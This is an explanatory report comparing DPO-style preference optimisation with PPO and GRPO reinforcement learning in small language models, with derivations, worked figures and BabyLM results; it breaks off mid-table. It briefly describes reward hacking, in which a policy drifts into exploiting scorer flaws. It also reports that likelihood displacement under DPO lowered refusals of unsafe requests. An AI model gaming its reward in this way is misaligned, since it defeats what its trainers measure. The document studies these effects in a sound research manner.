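# Preference optimisation versus reinforcement learning in small pretrained language models

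## What are preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and which models count as small?

Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for training a language model further once it has learnt to predict text. Preference optimisation usually uses a fixed collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better, and training makes that answer more probable relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A person, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use both to get models to follow instructions, hold a conversation or solve mathematical problems.

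Which of the two suits a small model better is an open question, and two recent experiments gave opposite results. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, trained a 135-million-parameter model on conversations between children and their caregivers and tested whether it could tell a child's real reply from a random one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard preference method, raised the model's score from 64.3% to 68.4%, while Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it to between 60.6% and 63.7%. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found the reverse at 1.5 billion parameters. A variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 58.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and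 DPO scored 49.1%.

### The language model as a policy

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that the tokens that really do come next in a large body of text get as high a probability as possible. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

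π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the answer's tokens. The letter π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) applies these terms to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the choice of the next token (often from more than 50,000 candidates), and the policy is the language model.

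Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so training uses their logarithms. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.01 and a log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of about −4.6. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable answer. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so long answers tend to have lower values than short ones, whatever their quality. Some preference methods, of which SimPO is the best known, correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens, which gives about −1.5 per token in the example.

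Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows pretraining. It trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the log-probability of those answers token by token, as pretraining did with ordinary text. The data contains no bad answers, so other answers lose probability only because the probabilities must add up to one. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning both usually start from the SFT model. A frozen copy of the starting model often serves as the reference model, which later training uses to measure how far the policy has moved.

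### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?". The model generates an answer by sampling one token at a time from its own probabilities. A scorer then returns a reward, say 1 if the answer ends in 42 and 0 otherwise. An update then changes the parameters slightly to raise the log-probability of the answer if the reward was higher than expected, or to lower it if the reward was lower. The cycle repeats with new answers from the updated model.

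An answer is better than expected when its advantage is positive. The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline, which estimates the average reward the policy would earn on that prompt. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) starts from the basic form of the update, which weights each token's log-probability by its advantage, so a positive advantage pushes the log-probability up and a negative one pushes it down. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes SFT in the same form, with a weight of 1 on every token of every example. In this form, the two differences between reinforcement learning and SFT are that in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself and the weight on an answer can be negative.

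Learning from the model's own attempts in this way is called exploration. These attempts are on-policy data, whereas offline data is collected before training begins. Exploration can strengthen a good answer that no dataset contains, but it can't directly strengthen one that the model never writes.

The source of the reward depends on the task. A short program can score answers to arithmetic problems. Nobody can write such a program for politeness or helpfulness, so developers ask another language model for a rating or train a separate reward model on human judgements. All of these methods produce an explicit reward, a number computed outside the policy during training.

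Scorers make mistakes, and a policy under training for nothing but reward tends to drift towards whatever the scorer overrates. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the extreme case, in which the output decays into incoherent text that happens to exploit flaws in the reward function. The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The quantity to maximise is then

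expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To compute it, one draws answers from the policy and averages log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they part.

A toy case shows the effect of β. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the good answer has a reward of 1 and the bad one 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the good answer a probability of about 0.73, because raising it further would increase the divergence penalty by more than the expected reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty is so small that the best policy gives the good answer nearly all the probability.

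*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* both present reinforcement learning with PPO and preference optimisation with DPO as two ways of solving this objective. If the two methods produce different results, the reason cannot simply be that their objectives differ.

### How PPO and GRPO keep the updates in check

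Schulman and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Sampling is slow, so one would like to take several update steps on each batch of samples, but with the plain objective this often led to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO watches the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives to an action and the probability that the old policy gave to it, the old policy being the one that produced the batch. For each action (for each token, in a language model) it maximises

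min( ratio · A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number, 0.2 in the original paper's example. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 by the nearest end of the range.

If a token has an advantage of +1, raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat for this batch. If the advantage is −1, lowering the probability stops improving the objective once the ratio falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum ensures that clipping doesn't block the correction of mistakes. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become *more* probable, with a ratio of 1.5, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so lowering the probability still improves the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score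 of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and of −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. Those policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the scores are weak evidence about language models, but language-model training uses the same mechanism unchanged.

The clip and the KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves. The clip limits each step relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so the policy can still move a long way over hundreds of batches. The KL penalty limits the total distance from the frozen reference model. PPO for language models commonly uses both, with the penalty subtracted from the reward at each token.

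PPO also needs the baseline, which it gets by training a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO in terms of the clip and the learned value function. *DeepSeekMath* points out two drawbacks of the value function. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to make a prediction at every token although the reward usually arrives only at the last.

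GRPO does away with it. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and the group supplies its own baseline:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token of an answer carries the same advantage, including the sensible steps in a solution that goes wrong at the end. (The figure of 0.433 comes from dividing by four when averaging the squared deviations. Software that divides by three arrives at a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which it means.)

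Under this formula, a success counts for more when it is rare. If three of four answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of only +0.58, while the single failure gets −1.73. If all four answers earn the same reward, whether all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO keeps PPO's clip. In *DeepSeekMath* it also keeps the KL penalty, moved from the reward to the loss, with β = 0.04 and groups of 64 answers. Later users have changed these settings. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits the KL term, and Li sets its weight to zero and uses groups of four. Readers therefore cannot tell from the name GRPO alone whether a model was penalised for moving away from its starting point. In Li's experiment the DPO loss contained a reference model and the GRPO objective had no KL penalty,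 so in that respect the two runs were solving different problems.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. Traditionally, a person reads two answers and picks one, but the word "preference" is now used more loosely. Lambert notes that a strong language model does the judging in most of today's popular datasets. The pairs for the recent open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 involved hardly any judging, because the better answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the worse ones from a model with 0.6 billion. Padovani and colleagues paired a child's real reply with a randomly chosen one. Li's pairs came from a model's own attempts at the GSM8K training problems.

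To get from comparisons to scores, researchers nearly always use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

Here y_w and y_l are the winning and losing answers, and r_w and r_l are their scores. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

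Scores of 2 and 1 produce the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101, so comparisons can show which of two answers to a prompt is better and by how much, but not how good either is in absolute terms. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When the label never varies, as when the real reply always beats the random one, a larger lead in score always fits the data slightly better, so no finite lead fits perfectly.

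Training a reward model makes the observed choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all pairs. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the better answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. In the established method, the trained reward model then provides the rewards for PPO. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly with the same loss, replacing each score with a quantity computed from the policy and the reference model.

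Xu and colleagues call methods of the second sort "reward-free" and those with a reward model "reward-based". The term "reward-free" is useful but can mislead. Here it means that a method trains no separate reward model and receives no explicit reward. Such a method still gets information about quality from the labels on the pairs. A method can also lack a reward model without being reward-free. GRPO with a program that checks answers, for example, receives an explicit reward for every answer.

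In reinforcement learning theory, a similar phrase, "reward-free exploration", has a different meaning. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that first explores an environment without a reward function, then receives one or more reward functions and must work out good policies for them from the data it has gathered. One round of exploration can serve any number of goals, but it requires more exploration, by a factor that grows with the number of states in the environment. Ordinary DPO is nearly the opposite, because it does no exploration and never receives a reward function.

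### Which models count as small

What counts as a small language model has changed over time. GPT-2, a landmark model when it was released, had 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. In this report, a small model has at most about 3 billion parameters. The experiments fall into three size bands, two of small models and one of larger models for comparison.

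| Band | Examples | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 million parameters | Padovani and colleagues: 135 million | Pretrained from scratch on 10 million words of dialogue |
| 0.5 to 3 billion | Li: 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion | General-purpose models that already follow instructions (Qwen 2.5 Instruct) |
| 7 billion upwards, for comparison | Li: 7 billion; *DeepSeekMath*: 7 billion; Xu and colleagues: up to 34 billion | General-purpose or specialised models, usually after SFT |

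As the last column shows, the bands differ in more than size. Models in the second band have about ten times as many parameters as those in the first, but they can also already attempt a mathematics problem when asked, while a first-band model has been trained only on family conversation. A difference in results between the bands may therefore come from the number of parameters, the pretraining, or the instruction training that the larger models received before the experiment began.

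### Three candidate explanations

DPO may have succeeded in the 135-million-parameter model because the model is so small. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model itself writes, and a weak model may write few good answers to reward. A preference method is given good answers in its training data. If this explanation is right, the disadvantage of reinforcement learning should shrink as models grow, provided the task, data and starting recipe stay the same.

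The second possible explanation is the structure of the methods. A preference loss contrasts two given answers, while PPO and GRPO weight the model's own answers by a number. This difference exists at every model size, so any advantage it causes should also appear in large models. Because the methods share an objective, they should reach the same policy given perfect optimisation and unlimited data. A structural advantage would therefore have to come from which answers the model trains on or how the loss turns a comparison into an update.

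Another possible explanation is that the experiments gave the two methods different information. Padovani and colleagues trained DPO on pairs built the same way as the test pairs, whereas PPO received scores for other things, such as word overlap with another model's reply. In Li's experiment, GRPO may have had the advantage, because it had new answers checked throughout training while DPO had only a fixed set of pairs. If this explanation is right, the gap should narrow once both methods get the same information, whatever the size of the model.

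The three can also operate together. A small model may rarely write a good answer, which harms only a method that relies on answers the model writes itself. The harm looks larger if the rival method's data included good answers.

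## How does a preference objective train a model without being given rewards?

DPO uses the model's own probabilities in place of a reward. This is possible because the KL-penalised objective described above has an exact solution. Each reward function leads to one best policy, and that policy and the reference model together determine the reward, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation to turn the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy itself.

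### Deriving the loss in four steps

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, divides the derivation into four steps. It starts from the objective, expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), and finds the policy that maximises it:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. In the earlier toy case with β = 1, the products are 0.5 × 2.718 = 1.359 for the good answer and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the bad one. Their sum Z is 1.859, so the good answer's probability is 1.359 / 1.859 = 0.73.

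This step assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers. A real network may be unable to match π* exactly, and a small one has fewer parameters to do it with.

Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the toy case, the good answer's log-ratio is log(0.731 / 0.5) = 0.38 and log Z is 0.62, which add up to its reward of 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible text. The formula also works only if the reference model gives the answer a probability above zero. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) add in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that the resulting reward is poorly calibrated where that probability is very small.

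The third step gets rid of Z(x) by substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β · log(π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

This assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labels. The assumption fails when preferences are circular, as noted earlier, or when annotators want different things.

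Finally, one replaces the unknown π* with the policy under training, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, and adjusts θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

DPO loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

Minimising this loss yields π* only if the pairs are numerous and cover the answers that matter, the network can represent π*, and the optimiser finds the minimum. The change of variables loses no generality, because Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent of the form β · log(π / π_ref) that predicts the same preferences and has the same best policy. This quantity is the implicit reward.

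Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation must also assume that π* gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the other one. The algebra does not use this assumption, since Z(x) cancels whichever answer is likelier. But their argument does show that, under the objective DPO shares with reinforcement learning, the best policy can still favour the worse answer. Suppose the better answer's reward is higher by 1, β is 0.1, and the reference model gives the better answer a log-probability 15 lower than the worse one's. The best policy reduces this gap by 1 / 0.1 = 10, so the better answer's log-probability is still 5 lower. Yang and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning would reach the same result. They warn that in practice the DPO loss can fall steadily while the worse answer remains likelier.

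### What one update does

The log-ratio of an answer, log(π_θ / π_ref), measures how much training has raised or lowered its log-probability. Call the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's the gap, and β times the gap the margin. The DPO loss is then −log σ(margin), and one training step on a pair moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−margin) · [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x) ]

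The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The bracket therefore pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with equal weight. The factor σ(−margin) weights the pair by the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong order. It is close to 1 for a badly misordered pair and close to 0 for a pair that the policy already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. The factor β scales the whole step.

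Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one has −3. The gap is 5, which multiplied by β gives a margin of 0.5. The loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474 and the weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378, or 0.0378 once multiplied by β. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical, every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If training had gone wrong and the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.974 and the weight 0.622.

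The DPO update resembles the reinforcement learning update, which weights the log-probability of each answer by its advantage. DPO gives the chosen answer a positive weight and the rejected answer a negative weight of the same size. The label identifies the better answer, and the policy and reference model determine the size of the weight.

### The good answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it does not determine whether either answer becomes more or less likely. Suppose both answers start with a log-probability of −20, and training moves the chosen answer to −22 and the rejected one to −30. The log-ratios are then −2 and −10, and the gap is 8. With β = 0.1, the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.371, although the chosen answer is now about seven times less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had risen to −12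 and the rejected one had stayed at −20.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' log-probability during successful training. Probabilities must add up to one, so other answers gain the probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose. The paper calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

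To find out whether displacement needs complicated data, they trained each model with DPO on a single randomly picked prompt with one-token answers, after a short round of SFT on the chosen tokens. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

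| Model | Chosen and rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
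| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the SFT phase. The single-prompt experiment shows that it can occur without many examples or long answers, and Razin and colleagues also observed it in models that had skipped SFT. The largest of the three models had the steepest single fall, so the problem is not limited to small models.

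Their explanation starts with how the network scores tokens. The network summarises the text so far as a vector, the hidden state, and each token has its own vector. A token's score is the inner product of the two (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates), and a higher score means a higher probability. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens' vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token.

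For example, if No is (2, 0), Never is (3, 1) and Yes is (−2, 0), then the direction No − Never is (−1, −1). A step of (−1, −1) lowers the score of No by 2 and of Never by 4, and raises the score of Yes by 2. No gains 2 relative to Never, as the loss requires, but Yes gains 4 relative to No.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states along the chosen and rejected texts. They picked subsets of 512 pairs at five levels of this score from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model, and trained the models on each subset separately. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, though on the subsets with the lowest scores they gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the texts and the similarity of their last hidden states, did not predict the effect.

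Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the models had written themselves. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. DPO instead reduced the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, after correcting for length, raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than this filtering did.

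More recent experiments show the same movement in models of a few hundred million parameters. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from a dialogue dataset. Between the first and the thousandth pass over the data, the average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. Ordinary preference training uses far fewer than a thousand passes, but the figure for the chosen answers had already fallen to −280.5 after a hundred. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both log-probabilities can fall in Pythia-410M while probability concentrates on outputs to which the model already assigned high probability.

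*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an earlier analysis that called this concentration the squeezing effect. When an update lowers one token's score, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.90 gets an increase about eleven times as large as one with 0.08. The same work cites a claim that DPO inevitably lowers the chosen answer's probability, but Razin and colleagues measured gains on dissimilar pairs.

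Pairs can also interfere with one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on a single pair raised the chosen answer and lowered the rejected one, but it also raised other answers with similar meanings. When the model trained on 64 prompts together, updates from one pair affected related answers elsewhere. The paper suggests this as a possible cause of displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced much of the fall in the chosen answers' likelihood to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapsed. Adding a regularisation term aimed at such tokens kept that likelihood close to its original level under DPO.

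A test that compares the probabilities of two given answers measures nearly the same difference that DPO trains, so it cannot reveal displacement. Displacement can show up when the trained model writes its own answers, because the probability lost by the pair may have gone to something worse than either.

### How IPO, SimPO, ORPO and KTO change the loss

Later methods keep the idea of a direct loss but alter what it compares or how far it pushes. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) gives the gap a target:

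IPO loss = ( gap − 1 / (2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The worked pair above has a gap of 5, so its IPO loss is zero and it stops contributing to the update. A pair with a gap of 8 has a loss of 9, and the update reduces its gap. DPO would keep widening both gaps, because when the labels always prefer the same response, its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) measured a gap of 1,540 under DPO after 2,000 steps, while under IPO the gap stayed around its target of 5. Label noise limits the gap under DPO. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the best gap is log((1 − ε) / ε) / β, which is 22 when one label in ten is wrong and β = 0.1. In a noise experiment, DPO's final gap was 1,041 with clean labels, 114 with 5% of them wrong and 64 with 20% wrong. IPO therefore mainly helps by preventing unlimited growth of the gap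 when labels are clean. It still sets a target only for the gap, and Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO too.

SimPO removes the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, with |y| standing for an answer's length in tokens:

SimPO loss = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ )

The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen answer should beat the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the rejected answer has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The chosen answer is likelier as a whole, but its average per token is −2, against −1.5 for the rejected one. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the value inside the brackets is −4 + 3 − 0.5 = −1.5 and the loss is 1.70, so SimPO treats the pair as misordered. SimPO has no reference model, so unlike DPO it is not based on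 a KL-penalised objective, and its β does not set a penalty for moving away from a reference.

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) also does without a reference model. It adds a term comparing the chosen and rejected answers to the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, so supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation happen in one training stage. The added term uses the odds of each answer, π / (1 − π), and falls as the chosen answer's odds grow relative to the rejected answer's. The SFT term directly counteracts displacement because it depends on the chosen answer's own probability, not just on the difference between the two answers.

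Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. It keeps the reference model and compares each answer's log-ratio with a common baseline, pushing the log-ratios of good answers above the baseline and those of bad answers below it. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the two kinds of label can carry different weights, following the finding in psychology that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

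### What β and the reference model control

In the derivation, β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β should let the policy move further. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models with an instruction-following benchmark. The Mistral-based model's score rose from 7.6 before DPO to 14.0 with β = 0.1 and 16.3 with β = 0.01, then fell to 12.4 with β = 0.005. The other model, Tulu 2, did best with β = 0.02 and degenerated at 0.005. Both models did best with a β smaller than the 0.1 their original developers had used.

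Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, attributes part of this sensitivity to β having two effects. It sets the preference scale, which is how large a gap counts as a confident preference. A gap of 5 means a 62% chance that the chosen answer wins when β is 0.1, and a 99% chance when β is 1. But β also multiplies the gradient, which makes it an optimisation scale, much like a learning rate. At the start of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has size β / 2, so cutting β from 0.1 to 0.002 makes this gradient fifty times smaller.

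Lowering β therefore moves the best policy further from the reference model but also slows training towards it. Kruzhilov models the combined effect by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the pull falls below some tolerance τ. The gap at that point is log(β / τ − 1) / β, or zero if β is at most 2τ. With τ = 0.0006, close to the value he estimated, the gap is 0 for β = 0.001, 424 for β = 0.002 and 275 for β = 0.01. In his experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the measured divergence from the reference model was also highest at an intermediate β, at 0.83 per token for β = 0.002, compared with 0.54 for β = 0.01.

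His remedy is to divide the DPO loss by β and subtract a constant:

normalised loss = (1 / β) · log( (1 + exp(−β · gap)) / 2 )

This loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss, but its pull on the gap is σ(−β · gap), without the β in front. In the worked pair, the pull is 0.378 instead of 0.0378. The new loss lets one change β without also changing the step size, but Kruzhilov does not claim that it trains better models than a well-tuned DPO run. The link between β and step size was clearest with plain gradient descent. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale the steps themselves, which partly hides the link except at very small β.

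The ordinary loss is also a poor way to compare runs that use different values of β. Two of Kruzhilov's runs had almost identical validation losses, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model, and their win rates on an instruction-following benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. A comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning that tries only one β and one learning rate may therefore measure how far the DPO model happened to move from the reference model.

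A long or unusual answer has a low log-probability under any model, so DPO uses the log-ratio, which counts only how far the policy's log-probability has moved from the reference model's. The reference model is frozen and its gradient is zero, so within a DPO update it affects only the weight on a pair, not the direction of the step. Its log-probabilities can be computed once and stored, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. When Liu and colleagues replaced the log-ratio with the policy's own log-probability, the model could end up writing answers twice as long.

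Because the implicit reward is measured relative to the reference model, the trained policy also keeps much of that model's ranking of answers. Liu and colleagues found that, in the Mistral-based model with β = 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 71.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The policy's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly, up from 43.5% before training. Most of the improvement came from narrowing the lead of worse answers without reversing it. Using a stronger model as the reference helped only when it resembled the policy being trained. If there is no SFT model to use as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first making one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers.

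The reference model restrains DPO less directly than it restrains PPO with a KL penalty. PPO computes the penalty on whatever answers the policy has just generated, while the DPO loss contains only the log-probabilities of answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds at the optimum but not before training reaches it. If training raises the probability of an answer that appears in no pair, no term in the loss lowers it again.

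## What happens when models of about 100 million parameters are trained both ways?

Padovani and colleagues found that DPO helped a 135-million-parameter model and PPO harmed it. They submitted their models to the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Several other groups trained models of this size with feedback from a larger model, and some got good results from PPO. Very few compared preference optimisation with reinforcement learning directly, but the groups' experiments show that results depend strongly on what the feedback measures and how researchers test the model.

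### Training on a child's share of words

The challenge limits most entrants to 100 million words of text, and a stricter track allows only 10 million. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child encounters between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, while the largest language models train on roughly ten trillion.

In 2025 the organisers added an interaction track, and *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules. A small student model may learn from a larger teacher model, which can rate its answers, correct them or write new text for it. The student may read at most 100 million different words, including the teacher's, and may write at most 100 million of its own. It has no access to the teacher's weights, internal states or token probabilities.

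A teacher's rating can serve as a reward for PPO, and a teacher's correction can serve as the better answer in a preference pair. The organisers planned a baseline of each kind. For the PPO baseline, a reward model trained on family conversations would predict whether the caregiver would respond to an utterance with something like a request for clarification, and utterances predicted to draw no such response would earn a reward. For the other baseline, a teacher would rewrite the student's text and SimPO would train the student to prefer the rewritten version.

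Most of the challenge's tests use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect, and count how often the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability. BLiMP tests grammar this way, and Zorro does the same with words that occur in speech to children. The entity-tracking test describes objects moving in and out of boxes and offers five statements about what a box now contains. These tests don't require the model to write anything.

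### One dialogue model and six kinds of further training

Padovani and colleagues pretrained a Llama-style model for ten epochs on 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations between children and caregivers. The text was grouped into sets of three consecutive turns, with the speakers labelled.

The DPO dataset was built from new exchanges in which a child replies to a caregiver. The child's real reply was the better answer, and a random child utterance with the same number of words was the worse one. After "what is that?", for example, one child said "it looks like a gun", and the random alternative was "you do it like that". The dataset excludes pairs in which the child repeated the caregiver's words, because a model could pick out those replies by the repetition alone. About 26,000 pairs remained, 18,000 for training and 8,000 for testing.

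A second DPO run replaced the child's real reply with a synthetic one from Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model instructed to answer the caregiver as a young child would. The worse answer was still a random utterance from a real child.

The PPO runs started from the same pretrained model but used no pairs. The model replied to caregiver utterances, and one of four rewards scored each reply:

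- Word overlap measured how many words the reply shared with a single reply from the Llama teacher.
- Semantic similarity compared the same two replies after another network had turned each into a vector that represents its meaning.
- A judge model, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, rated the reply from 0 to 5 for fluency and fit.
- Teacher confidence compared the log-probability that the Llama teacher gave to the reply with those it gave to ten replies of its own. A reply that did at least as well as six of the ten earned 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

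All scores in the table are percentages of correct choices. The first two columns show scores on the dialogue test, one with real and random replies matched by number of words and the other by number of tokens.

| Training | Dialogue (words) | Dialogue (tokens) | BLiMP | Zorro | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 64.3 | 63.8 | 56.1 | 65.5 | 30.7 |
| DPO, real replies | 68.4 | 67.6 | 55.6 | 64.8 | 32.7 |
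| DPO, synthetic replies | 64.9 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 | 31.3 |
| PPO, word overlap | 62.0 | 61.0 | 55.1 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
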